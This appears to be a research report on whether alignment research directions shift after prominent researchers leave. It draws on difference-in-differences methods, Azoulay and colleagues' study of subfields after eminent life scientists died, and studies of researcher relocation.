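# Measuring whether alignment research directions shift after prominent researchers leave

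## The question and the comparison it needs

When a well-known researcher leaves an AI alignment team, the work they led can shrink, continue at another organisation, or give way to other people's ideas. Economists have studied the same question in biomedicine by following the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active. Alignment researchers usually leave by resigning or moving to a competitor, and they usually keep working.

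Alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Arb Research, a group that reviews the field every year, defines it as work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. Much of it comes from company teams, notably at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from non-profits such as Redwood Research, university groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some of it appears only online, on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site that opened under that name in October 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Several of these groups often work on the same topic. For example, Arb Research lists Redwood, the UK institute and all three companies under AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of a model even if it is working against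 its developers.

A researcher can therefore leave an institution and keep working on the same topic, or change topics within the field, so anyone making a claim about an "exit" has to specify which kind they mean. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a narrative account of the leading AI companies, describes safety researchers who left OpenAI and continued their programmes at a rival. In such a case, the old employer's output on a topic can collapse while the field's total stays the same. The question is also of much interest only when the researcher is prominent. Here, a star is a researcher whose publications, citations, funding or position are far above the field's average, by a rule the investigator fixes before seeing any results.

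### Three answers

The best-known answer comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins less by persuasion than because "its opponents eventually die" and younger people grow up used to it. Sociologists of science call this Planck's principle. According to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), tests have given little support to the principle as a claim about stubborn old scientists and revolutionary theories. The paper examines a narrower version about ordinary research, where no decisive new truth is at issue and people compete for attention. In this version, an eminent person may keep others out of a subfield just by being there.

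On this view, a departure brings renewal, even if nobody was keeping outsiders out. *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), a summary from the American Economic Association, explains that people with different ideas stay away on their own because the community around a star has already settled which questions matter and how to study them. Once the star is gone, the topic looks more open. This view predicts that outsiders, meaning people who never wrote with the star and had published little or nothing on the topic, will publish more papers on it and draw on ideas from elsewhere. The star's collaborators may well publish fewer at the same time.

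The opposite possibility is that the topic declines. It may have depended on the star to raise the money, hire the people and decide what was worth doing next. Without the star, the collaborators scatter to other subjects and nobody takes their place. Parts of alignment look vulnerable to this. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* sorted the literature into five clusters and found that the most theoretical one, "alignment foundations", had the most unequal distribution of articles per researcher. It describes that work as insular and "pushed by comparatively few researchers". Losing one of them could remove a good part of the output, and the insularity might also put off newcomers, which would make renewal harder. If the topic declines in this way, collaborators' papers should fall and outsiders' papers should not rise to replace them.

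A departure may also change very little. If money, the available models and company priorities set the topics, then whoever fills the post will work on roughly the same things, and papers by collaborators and outsiders will continue as they would have anyway. The largest area of alignment work fits this description fairly well. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, in some sense of the term, work on "iterative alignment", adjusting models by optimising their outputs. They work in the companies' post-training teams, and most of the industry funds the work. One resignation seems unlikely to change its direction. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where market signals guide the choice of approach.

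On the other side, Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". An executive has reasons to describe his company that way, but if the remark is even partly right, research directions depend on which researchers stay and which leave.

### Why a before-and-after count is not enough

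Comparing the number of papers on a topic before and after a researcher leaves would almost always be misleading in alignment, because the whole field has been growing so fast. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity since 2015. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and put the share on safety at 0.5% in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The conferences grew from 6,946 to 20,160 papers over those years, so the shares imply roughly 35 safety papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025. Nearly any topic that lost a prominent researcher in that period would have more papers afterwards, so a raw count would make departures appear to increase research.

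The count doesn't show the counterfactual, which is what the topic would have become if the star had stayed. The star-exit effect is the difference between that and what actually happened. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and stories about single organisations tend to omit it. For example, when a leader left the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that works on risks of vast suffering, a commenter on *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* credited his solo-authored research agenda with setting the stage for years of work. The organisation's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) later reported substantial progress on "two new agendas" under an interim research director, one of them on "personas". The exit may have caused this apparent change of direction, but Arb Research's map of the field also includes work on the personas that language models adopt, so the organisation might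 have moved that way under its old leader too.

We can estimate the missing counterfactual by comparing a topic that lost a star (the treated topic) with a similar topic that did not (the control topic). Suppose the treated topic has 40 papers in the two years before the exit and 50 in the two years after, while the control topic goes from 40 to 44 over the same period. The treated topic grew by a factor of 1.25 and the control by a factor of 1.10. If the treated topic would otherwise have grown like the control, it would have reached 44 papers, so the estimated effect of the exit is 1.25/1.10, or an increase of about 14%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares two changes instead of two levels. Subtracting the changes gives an effect of six papers (10 − 4), but dividing works better when the topics differ in size.

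The total of +14% does not yet distinguish between the three answers, since they disagree about who writes the papers. So the count has to separate the star's collaborators from everyone else. It also has to leave out papers with the star's own name on them, as Azoulay and colleagues do; otherwise the topic would shrink automatically when the star left. The control topic needs the same treatment, with its own star who stayed, that star's collaborators, and a pretend exit on the real date. Suppose that in both topics collaborators wrote 10 of the original 40 papers, and that in the control topic both groups then grew by 10%, to 11 and 33. Results like these would fit each answer:

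| Answer | Papers by collaborators | Papers by everyone else | All papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renewal | 10 to 8 (−27%) | 30 to 42 (+27%) | 40 to 50 (+14%) |
| Decline | 10 to 6 (−45%) | 30 to 33 (0%) | 40 to 39 (−11%) |
| No change | 10 to 11 (0%) | 30 to 33 (0%) | 40 to 44 (0%) |

The percentages compare each group with the same group in the control topic, so a rise from 30 to 33 counts as zero. Under renewal, the extra papers in the "everyone else" column should come mainly from outsiders rather than the star's old competitors within the topic.

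If collaborators' papers instead rose from 10 to 17 and everyone else's only kept pace with the control at 33, the total would again be 50 and the overall estimate +14%, but the star's own collaborators would have taken over. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment and someone controls access to it. Large computing clusters and unreleased models seem to fit that description, so this outcome is a serious possibility for work inside AI companies.

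### What can go wrong with the comparison

The calculation depends on the two topics changing at similar rates before the exit, though they can differ in size. If the treated topic had already been growing by 25% every two years and the control by 10%, then the exit had no effect and the whole +14% is an error. An investigator can check whether the rates were similar by plotting both topics over several years before the exit.

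It also depends on the exit not affecting the control topic, which is hard to satisfy in a small field because newcomers to the treated topic may come from the control topic. If they did, and would otherwise have written two more papers there, the control would have reached 46 without the exit, and the better estimate would be 50/46, or about +9%. A more distant control topic reduces this problem but is less likely to have been following the same trend as the treated topic.

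Confounders are the harder problem, and no choice of dates removes them. A confounder affects both the departure and the research, so its effect on the research can be mistaken for an effect of the departure. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of anything that influences both topics equally, such as the growth of the conferences, but not of anything that influences only the treated topic. After Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare reports. A shortage like that can both drive a leader out and reduce the number of papers the team publishes, which would then have fallen even if the leader had stayed.

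Reorganisations raise the same difficulty. The Next Web reports that in 2026 OpenAI's head of safety left as the company merged safety into its research organisation, and a later change in output could come from either event. Publication policy can also change the number of papers without changing the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish on the risks of highly capable AI. If he is right, a fall in papers after an exit might partly reflect what the company let people publish.

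### Whether anyone has measured it

No published study appears to compare alignment research topics before and after a prominent researcher leaves. The closest work is a simulation by Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences and linked authors who had written together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. They then removed the best-connected authors and measured again. The share rose to 85.8% with 100 authors removed, 89.7% with 200, and 90.7% with 400.

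So contact between the two communities depends on a fairly small set of people. This is useful to know, but it is little evidence about the effects of real departures. In the simulation, everyone who remains does not react to the deletions. No coauthor finds a new partner or drops the subject, and no outsider comes in. Those reactions are what would distinguish renewal, decline and no change. The simulation also removes a hundred people at a time, completely, whereas a researcher who changes employer usually keeps publishing.

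Researchers have measured departures in AI more broadly, but they looked at other outcomes. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) analysed the flows of researchers between universities and industry. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. The study found that the departures had a negative effect on AI start-ups founded by students of those universities. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) adds that the effect was largest when tenured professors had left four to six years before the students graduated. Although this finding concerns start-ups rather than research topics, the delay is a reason not to read too much into the first year or two after a departure. The same source suggests future research on how departures affect knowledge creation at the universities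 left behind.

For now, people in alignment mostly settle such questions by impression. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, readers disagreed about whether the agenda of a disbanded OpenAI team was still being pursued. One saw meaningful overlap between the old agenda and work that continued under a different name. Another had gathered from press coverage that the team was fully dissolved, and had not seen new work towards its stated goal. Either could be right, but neither had a count or a control topic to support their view. This report can therefore assess only a possible test, not a result. A test of this kind has been run in biomedicine.

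## What happened to subfields when eminent life scientists died

Deaths are easier to study than other exits because a scientist who dies stops working everywhere at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the research. A scientist who moves or is dismissed may keep publishing. Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields that had lost an eminent life scientist with similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published about a fifth less in the affected subfields, while other scientists published somewhat more.

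### Choosing the scientists and the subfields

The authors started with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant labour market, each of whom met at least one of eight criteria. The exact thresholds are in the study's online appendix, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, *Does Science One Funeral at a Time?* (the title page omits a word). Five of the criteria reward a whole career:

- grants above the 95th percentile from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)
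- a place among the 250 most cited researchers in a broad field
- at least 17 patents
- election to the National Academy of Sciences
- election to the National Academy of Medicine

The other three are awards and prizes that recognize promising scientists earlier in their careers. There are so many criteria because no definition of a star is generally accepted, and because a single strict one, such as election to the National Academy of Sciences, would have left too few deaths to detect an effect.

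Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age was 61. The publication data run to 2006, so they cover at least three years after each death.

To define the subfields, the study started with the papers on which each dead scientist was last author during the last five years of life. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. The study then collected the articles that PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, lists as related to each paper. PubMed's software compares titles, abstracts and keywords assigned by professional indexers. It does not use citations or coauthorship, which is important because a subfield made up of papers that cite the dead scientist would exclude newcomers who draw on other work, and the study was meant to detect those newcomers.

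For example, Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers between 1998 and 2002. One of them, on how yeast forms spores, has 72 related articles, which together make up one subfield. Doing this for all 452 scientists gave 3,076 subfields. The subfields are so narrow that half of all pairs belonging to the same scientist have no article in common.

The authors chose control papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two stars had to be within five years of each other in age, and the two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. The authors also removed the few controls that PubMed listed as related to the treated paper. One of the ten controls for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos. A control subfield therefore resembles its treated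 subfield in standing and age, but its subject may be quite different, so newcomers to the treated subfield are unlikely to have come from the control.

Matching produced 31,142 control subfields around 5,809 living scientists, each given a pretend year of death. In the year of the real or pretend death, the average treated subfield had 76 papers and the average control had 77. The two groups had also followed similar paths up to then, although the matching did not require this.

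### The regression

The authors estimated the effect with the following equation, where $i$ is a subfield and $t$ a year:

$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\left[\beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{After}_{it} + \beta_2 (\text{After}_{it} \times \text{Treat}_i) + f(\text{Age}_{it}) + \delta_t + \gamma_i\right]$$

- $y_{it}$ is the number of papers in the subfield that year, without the star's own.
- $\gamma_i$ is a constant for each subfield. It absorbs lasting differences, such as some subfields being larger than others.
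- $\delta_t$ is a constant for each calendar year, which absorbs the general growth in journals and articles.
- $f(\text{Age}_{it})$ allows for the subfield's age, counted from the year of the paper that defined it. Subfields tend to grow and then fade.
- $\text{After}_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 in the year after the real or pretend death. Its coefficient $\beta_1$ picks up any remaining change around that date that treated and control subfields share.
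- $\text{After}_{it} \times \text{Treat}_i$ is 1 only after a real death, so $\beta_2$ is the star-exit effect.

The model's terms are all inside an exponential, so their effects multiply. $e^{\beta_2}$ is one growth ratio divided by another, as in the example of the two topics with 40 papers each, so a coefficient of $\beta_2$ means a proportional change of $e^{\beta_2} - 1$.

This is a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. It can handle zeros, which matters because 31% of the subfield-years contain no papers. The estimates remain valid even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the equation describes their average correctly.

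The standard errors are also clustered by star. If a scientist worked in seven subfields, one death affects all seven, so clustering allows for their results being related instead of counting them as seven independent pieces of evidence.

### Who published less and who published more

The main estimates are below. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Papers counted | Coefficient (standard error) | Change | 95% interval |
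| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.051 (0.029) | +5.2% | −0.6% to +11.4% |
| By collaborators | −0.232 (0.057) | −20.7% | −29.1% to −11.3% |
| By non-collaborators | 0.082 (0.029) | +8.6% | +2.5% to +14.9% |

These estimates are consistent with each other. Collaborators wrote about 11% of the papers at baseline, so the total should change by roughly 0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ 5.4%, close to the direct estimate of 5.2%. For every 100 papers that a subfield would otherwise have produced, it lost about 2.3 from collaborators and gained about 7.7 from everyone else.

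By this arithmetic, the gain is about three times the loss. Azoulay and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss welfare, describing the entrants' additional output as "largely offset" by the collaborators' decline. Their caution is reasonable because the interval for all papers includes zero, but the point estimates suggest a net increase.

The changes are small in absolute terms. Non-collaborators wrote an average of about 3.3 papers per subfield per year, so an 8.6% increase is roughly one extra paper every three or four years. The increase is also relative to the controls. In the raw averages, activity in both groups peaks about two years before the death and then falls, but more slowly in the subfields that lost a star. Someone watching only one of these subfields would probably have seen it shrink and concluded that the death had hurt it.

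The effects grew over time, and nothing similar appears in the years before the death. NIH grants followed the same pattern as papers, with about 23% fewer awards supporting collaborators' work and 12% more supporting non-collaborators' work. Combining all of a star's subfields gave similar results, except that the collaborators' decline was smaller, so the −20.7% figure depends somewhat on the narrow definition of a subfield.

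### How the direction changed

A rise in non-collaborators' papers would mean little for a subfield's direction if the papers were minor or more of the same. To check whether they were minor, the study ranked each paper by its long-run citations against all articles from the same year. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the bottom three quarters hardly changed. Papers between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose by 13%, those between the 95th and 99th by 26%, and those in the top 1% by 38%. The 38% rise is from a small base, since the average treated subfield had only 1.3 such papers by the year of death.

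The new papers stayed on the subfield's main topics. Non-collaborators' output rose by about 10% among the papers most similar to the star's own, while the estimate for less similar papers was 3% and statistically insignificant. The sources of ideas changed more than the topics did. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14%, with no increase among those that cited any work from it. The increase was also limited to papers with mostly recent references.

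The break with the star's own work was less complete. Non-collaborators published 16% more papers that did not cite the star and 8% more that did, so they still used the star's results, but in a shrinking share of their papers.

The extra papers were moderately disruptive rather than revolutionary. In the appendix, Azoulay and colleagues measured disruption with an index that treats an article as building on earlier work if later papers cite both the article and its sources, and as displacing that work if they cite only the article. The extra papers fell in the middle of this scale, and the effect was close to zero at both ends.

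The authors then asked whether the new papers came from the star's old competitors. They calculated what share of each author's earlier work fell within the star's subfields:

| Share of the author's earlier papers in the star's subfields | Change in papers after the death |
| --- | --- |
| None | +12% |
| Up to 6% | +10% |
| 6% to 37% | 0% |
| Above 37% | −7% (not significant) |

So the growth came from outsiders. Few were beginners, and most had been publishing on other topics. Scientists who later entered the National Academies or became Howard Hughes investigators were especially likely to contribute, with a rise of 23%.

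However, the outsiders' total output neither rose nor fell, which implies that their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Biomedicine is so large that these lost papers would be spread across many other subfields, whereas in alignment they could come from the control topic.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the stars controlled funding and journals. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before their death, and another three had edited a journal. Leaving out these six made almost no difference to the results.

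Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. They point out that most of the entry followed the deaths of the most accomplished stars. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 13% when the star was above the median in citations, compared with 4% when the star was below it. For funding, the figures were 18% and 1%.

One result in the appendix doesn't fit this explanation well. For Academy members and Howard Hughes investigators alone, whom the paper calls the "elite of the elite", the estimated rise was only 3%. The interval runs from about −7% to +14%, so the true effect could still be large. Even so, the relationship between eminence and entry seems to depend on how eminence is measured. This is a problem for alignment, where few researchers have comparable grants or academy memberships, so a study would need a different measure.

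Results in the appendix also count against the explanation that the stars were old scientists with stale ideas. The effect came almost entirely from stars who died at 60 or younger (+11%, against +1% for older ones). Among the more-cited stars, entry was larger where the star had been using newer concepts than the rest of the subfield, and also where the subfield had been less active in recent years. Perhaps in these subfields a leading scientist was still doing up-to-date work but few others had joined in.

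The star's death was not always enough to bring outsiders in. The authors looked at the more-cited half of the stars and split their subfields in several ways:

- **How similar the papers were.** Non-collaborators' papers rose by 22% in the more loosely defined subfields and by 7% in the tighter ones.
- **How closely people worked together.** The rise was 14% where coauthorship was relatively open and 7% where the subfield was more of a clique.
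- **Whether collaborators sat on funding panels.** The rise was 14% where few or none did. Where more of them did, the estimate was −8%, though it comes from a small number of subfields and is very imprecise.

These comparisons, like those by eminence, are only correlations. Although deaths may be close to random, they don't randomize how cliquish a subfield is or how famous its star was. A close-knit subfield might attract few outsiders because its methods are difficult or its questions are nearly exhausted. The paper acknowledges this limitation and notes that the differences between the tighter and looser subfields were not statistically significant. The pattern is still somewhat convincing because the differences are in the same direction for every measure of cohesion.

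Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, studied sudden drops in citations in 28,504 of the same subfields. A subfield was more likely to collapse in this way if stars had written a larger share of its papers, or if the stars' collaborators held more of its NIH funding. The strongest predictor was social closeness between the people citing the work and the people producing it. A two-standard-deviation drop in diffusion across social groups raised the odds of collapse by 74%.

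Kang and colleagues interpret this as a bubble, in which a small group inflates ideas that others then fail to confirm. That is plausible for some subfields, but the link with stars is again a correlation, and they did not rerun the comparison between dead and living stars. The link still suggests caution in alignment, because a topic that one researcher dominates might lose attention even if that researcher stays. Azoulay and colleagues were partly protected against this problem because each control subfield also had a star.

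### Sudden and expected deaths

Treating a death as random is easiest to justify when it was unexpected. Of the 452 scientists, 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness. The circumstances of most of the other deaths could not be established. A scientist who expects to die can prepare chosen collaborators to take over the subfield, which the paper calls "intellectual estate planning". Illness may also reduce a star's activity well before death.

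The appendix reports the two groups separately:

| Papers by non-collaborators | Expected deaths | Sudden deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | +13.7% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Bottom quarter by citations | +4.4% (not significant) | −9.7% (not significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +16.3% | +9.4% (not significant) |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +23.9% | +27.5% |
| Top 1% | +39.5% | +36.3% |

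The overall 8.6% rise in the total number of papers comes mainly from expected deaths, with little sign of it after sudden deaths, which are the cleaner cases. This is probably the most serious weakness in the headline result. Azoulay and colleagues write in a footnote that their core results still hold for each cause of death, which seems too strong a claim for the total number of papers. But the estimate for sudden deaths is so imprecise (roughly −7% to +13%) that the data can't establish a real difference between the two groups.

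The rise in highly cited papers is much better supported, since it is about the same size in both. After a sudden death, outsiders may have written fewer minor papers and more important ones, leaving their total almost unchanged. The evidence that the content of these subfields changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that outsiders' total output grew.

Succession planning doesn't obviously explain the pattern either. If dying scientists had installed their collaborators as successors, outsiders should have entered less after an expected death than after an unexpected one, but they seem to have entered more. An illness may give outsiders time to notice that a place is opening up. An announced resignation may do the same, so an alignment study should record both when colleagues first learned of a departure and when it took effect.

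### What happened to the coauthors

An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), followed stars' coauthors instead of subfields. It used 112 sudden deaths and found a lasting 5% to 8% decline in the coauthors' publications, weighted by the standing of the journal. The 2008 working paper of the same name covers 5,267 coauthors, all faculty members rather than students, and pairs almost every one with a similar scientist whose star coauthor had survived.

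The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the coauthors did not recover afterwards. The authors suggest that it takes time to use up the star's last ideas, and that the loss may not hurt until a grant of three to five years runs out. This delay is another reason to look beyond the first year or two after a departure.

Most of these coauthors were not working with the star when the star died. On average, they had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the death. Excluding papers written with the star made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it. Losing an active partner therefore can't fully explain the decline.

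Losing a patron doesn't seem to explain the coauthors' decline either. Coauthors of stars with connections to NIH panels fared no worse than other coauthors, and neither did the stars' former students. The clearest difference was that coauthors who worked on subjects close to the star's declined more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, but concede that they could test only some versions of the patronage explanation.

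The 20.7% fall in the subfield study covers only collaborators' papers within the star's narrow subfields, while the fall of 5% to 8% covers everything a coauthor published. The samples and weighting also differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but the gap would make sense if many collaborators had moved to other topics and kept publishing. Similarly, an alignment team that stops writing about a topic after its leader goes may have become less productive or may just have changed its interests, and we can only tell which from data on the members' other papers.

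Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, a manuscript dated July 2026, look more closely at intellectual distance. They study 63 unexpected deaths between 1995 and 2008 and 9,263 star-coauthor pairs. To measure the distance between a star and a coauthor, they calculate how differently any two journals cite other journals, then average this over all pairings of the star's papers with the coauthor's. Two scientists who publish in journals with the same citation patterns therefore count as close even if they rarely cite each other.

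They find different patterns for quality and quantity:

- The loss of high-quality output was concentrated among coauthors who were intellectually close to the star.
- The number of papers fell for both close and distant coauthors, and fell least for those in between.

Si and Wang explain this by what coauthors lose when a star dies. Close coauthors lose someone who shares their expertise and passes on knowledge that is hard to write down. Distant coauthors lose a specialist whose skills they can't easily replace. Coauthors at a middling distance depend less on the star for either kind of expertise. The finding about close coauthors agrees with the earlier study, while the one about distant coauthors is newer and less robust. When Si and Wang estimated each group separately with a linear model, the distant group's output appeared to rise, but this result did not hold when they used a model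 for counts.

If alignment worked similarly, a departure would most affect people who shared the star's specialty and people in supporting roles, such as engineers who relied on the star for theory. Counting all former colleagues together would hide this.

### Whether the findings carry over to alignment

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields structured differently from biomedicine, where researchers mostly work in moderately sized laboratories within small and fairly independent subfields. They expect insiders to take over from the star in fields where research needs costly equipment, such as particle physics.

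They tested this as far as biomedicine allows by separating out the tenth of subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which also need a large shared infrastructure. The results were similar to those in other subfields: collaborators' papers fell by about 14% and non-collaborators' rose by about 9%, though neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. This is mildly reassuring, but a hospital outside one trial network may be able to join another or start a small trial, while a researcher outside an AI company may have no way to study a model the company hasn't released. Renewal by outsiders should therefore be weaker for alignment topics that depend on unreleased models than for those that need only public models or pen and paper.

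The paper also suggests that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. This could apply to theoretical alignment work, but small groups are not necessarily open. The survey that found that this work depends on few researchers also called it insular.

The study could not test whether its results hold for industrial research. It identified collaborators from a roster of US medical school faculty and records of NIH grantees, which did not cover authors at companies or foreign universities. A paper by a star's former student at a drug company would therefore normally count as a non-collaborator's. This error matters less in academic biomedicine, where it affects both treated and control subfields. In alignment, a similar roster of academics would miss many of a star's closest colleagues. If those colleagues then took over the topic, it would look like renewal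 by outsiders.

Finally, more entry is not always better. In the abstract of the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They dropped this claim from the published abstract, and in the article they call the welfare implications ambiguous. They note that gatekeeping may help a new field by giving people common assumptions and methods to build on, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks. Much of alignment is at that early stage. If a prominent researcher left and outsiders arrived with different methods, the topic might gain better ideas, or it might lose an approach that needed a few more years of concentrated work.

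## Death, relocation, dismissal and resignation as different kinds of exit

The effect of an exit depends on whether the star dies or leaves the field, the topic, the organisation or public research. A star who leaves public research still works on the topic but no longer publishes, perhaps because an employer keeps the results secret. The table shows how each exit probably affects four things the star provided. "Deterrence" means that outsiders avoid a topic because a dominant figure works on it. Azoulay and colleagues use it to explain why outsiders enter a topic after a star dies.

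| What the star leaves | New ideas on the topic | Mentoring of old colleagues | Control of money, posts and equipment | Deterrence of outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends, unless collaborators keep it up |
| The field | Mostly ends | May continue informally | Usually ends | Fades, if outsiders expect no return |
| The topic | Mostly ends | Continues if the star stays in the organisation | May continue, if the star still runs the team | Weakens |
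| The organisation | Continues elsewhere | Weakens | Ends there and may restart elsewhere | Continues |
| Public research | Continues out of sight | Continues for colleagues on the inside | Continues on the inside | Unclear |

These are expectations, not measured effects. The last cell is unclear because outsiders may see a gap in the literature or suspect that someone has already done the work in secret. Two kinds of exit can also happen together, as when a researcher resigns from a company and takes up a different topic at a university.

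The table omits dismissal and resignation because they describe who decided that the researcher would leave. If a dismissed researcher and one who resigned end up in the same kind of job, their exits remove the same things. The difference matters more for timing, because a researcher can hand over projects before a planned resignation but not before a sudden dismissal.

For alignment, the most important row is probably the one on leaving the organisation. The deterrence explanation predicts that outsiders will keep avoiding a topic after the star changes employer, because they still don't want to compete with the star. If the star had instead kept people out by deciding who could use the old employer's computing cluster, colleagues there might publish more on the topic after the exit, while people elsewhere would be unaffected. If outsiders everywhere published more even though the star was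 still active, deterrence would look like a poor explanation.

### Origin, destination and field

A star who dies does not join another organisation, so the study of deaths could simply count all the papers in a subfield. Studying a move requires three counts: papers at the organisation the star left (the origin), at the organisation the star joined (the destination) and in the whole field. The invented example below counts papers on one topic in the two years before and after a move. It leaves out the star's own papers and assumes that output on the control topics did not change.

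| Where the authors work | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Destination | 10 | 18 | +80% |
| Everywhere else | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Whole field | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The exit would seem to have badly damaged the topic if measured only at the origin, greatly helped it if measured only at the destination, and had no effect if measured only across the whole field.

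The total also doesn't show where the eight extra papers at the destination came from. Several colleagues may have followed the star and written the same papers they would have written anyway. Or the destination's existing staff may have switched from another topic, which then lost papers, while the star's old colleagues switched to something else. In the second case many people have changed what they work on, even though the total is the same. An investigator has to follow individual authors as well as organisations to tell these cases apart.

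### The people left behind

The largest study of relocation found that it helped the people who stayed. Sharoni (2024), in *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, linked US patent records to online professional profiles for about 300,000 inventors and identified roughly 49,900 who moved between local labour markets from 1990 to 2022. She matched 43,123 of them to non-movers with the same number of patent applications, the same year of first patenting and the same technology class when they last patented. She then compared 23,553 former co-inventors of the movers with 15,401 co-inventors of the matched non-movers.

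After the move, the co-inventors left behind applied for about 9% more patents per year than the comparison group, and citations to their patents rose by about 15%. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 2% to 16% for patents and 5% to 25% for citations. Inventors in the comparison group averaged half a patent per year, so a 9% rise is one extra patent per inventor about every 22 years. The gain became statistically significant after about three years and levelled off after about six.

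When stars died, by contrast, their coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8%. Sharoni's explanation is that someone who moves can still pass on ideas and make introductions. In the 2023 version of her paper, the share of those left behind who had a collaborator in the mover's new location rose from 4.4% to 19.6%, or to 11.3% without counting the mover. They also cited more patents from that location, and their output rose by a similar percentage when she excluded patents written with the mover.

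Her claim that the benefit came mainly from access to a new network is weaker. She bases it on the effect being significant only for people who had no earlier collaborators at the destination. But the estimated rise in patents was 10% for them and 9% for those who already had collaborators there. The second group was much smaller, which is enough to explain why its result was not significant. The difference in citations was larger (21% against 14%), but both estimates are imprecise.

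Selection could also explain the gain. Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin studied 10,004 elite scientists in *The Mobility of Elite Life Scientists* and found that the prolific ones were more likely to move. If inventors tend to move after a successful joint project, the colleagues who stay may benefit from the project rather than the move. Sharoni's matching accounts for past patenting but not for the reason for moving. She offers some evidence against this explanation. For example, the gain was about 12% when mover and stayer were of the same sex and absent when they were not, whereas a shared success should help both groups equally. That comparison, however, is only marginally significant.

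Most of her movers were also not stars. They had applied for an average of 2.6 patents when they moved, and about 18% of the moves were within the same firm. For alignment, the result is useful as evidence that a move need not hurt those left behind, but it does not estimate the effect of a leading figure leaving.

The only estimate here for stars points the other way. Amitabh Chandra and Connie Xu studied life scientists who changed institutions, and the July 2025 version of their paper, *Where Discovery Happens*, includes a small analysis of coauthors at the institution a star had left. Chandra and Xu estimate that these coauthors' output fell by 30% to 80%, but they describe the estimates as noisy. The paper measures output in logarithms elsewhere, and if it does so here, the coefficients imply a fall of about 26% to 55%.

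Several differences could explain the conflict with Sharoni. Chandra and Xu studied star researchers, and looked at papers in 15 leading journals instead of patents. A coauthor who loses access to a famous laboratory may produce as much work as before but find it much harder to publish in those journals. Closeness to the person who left is a less likely explanation, since in Sharoni's data the gain was largest for people who had shared more than one patent with the mover.

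Old colleagues may also go on using the star's ideas. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat's *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* looked at papers that 9,483 elite life scientists had published before moving. Scientists at the old location cited these papers almost as much after the star had left. The people left behind therefore seem to lose mainly what the star would have told them in person.

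### What a move does to the star

The star's own output may also change. Chandra and Xu estimated how much of a scientist's output depends on the institution. For example, if researchers at one institution produce 20% more on average than those at another, and a scientist who moves from the less productive institution to the more productive one becomes 10% more productive, the institution explains half the difference.

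The latest version, *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery* (Chandra and Xu, 2025), uses data on nearly 40,000 scientists who changed institutions and attributes 50% to 60% of the variation in output to institutions. Moving to a more productive institution raised output about as much as moving to a less productive one lowered it, so scientists who left a productive institution did not keep its advantages. A researcher who leaves a large AI company for a small non-profit might therefore produce less on the same topic, and the field would lose some of that researcher's output even though the researcher stayed in it.

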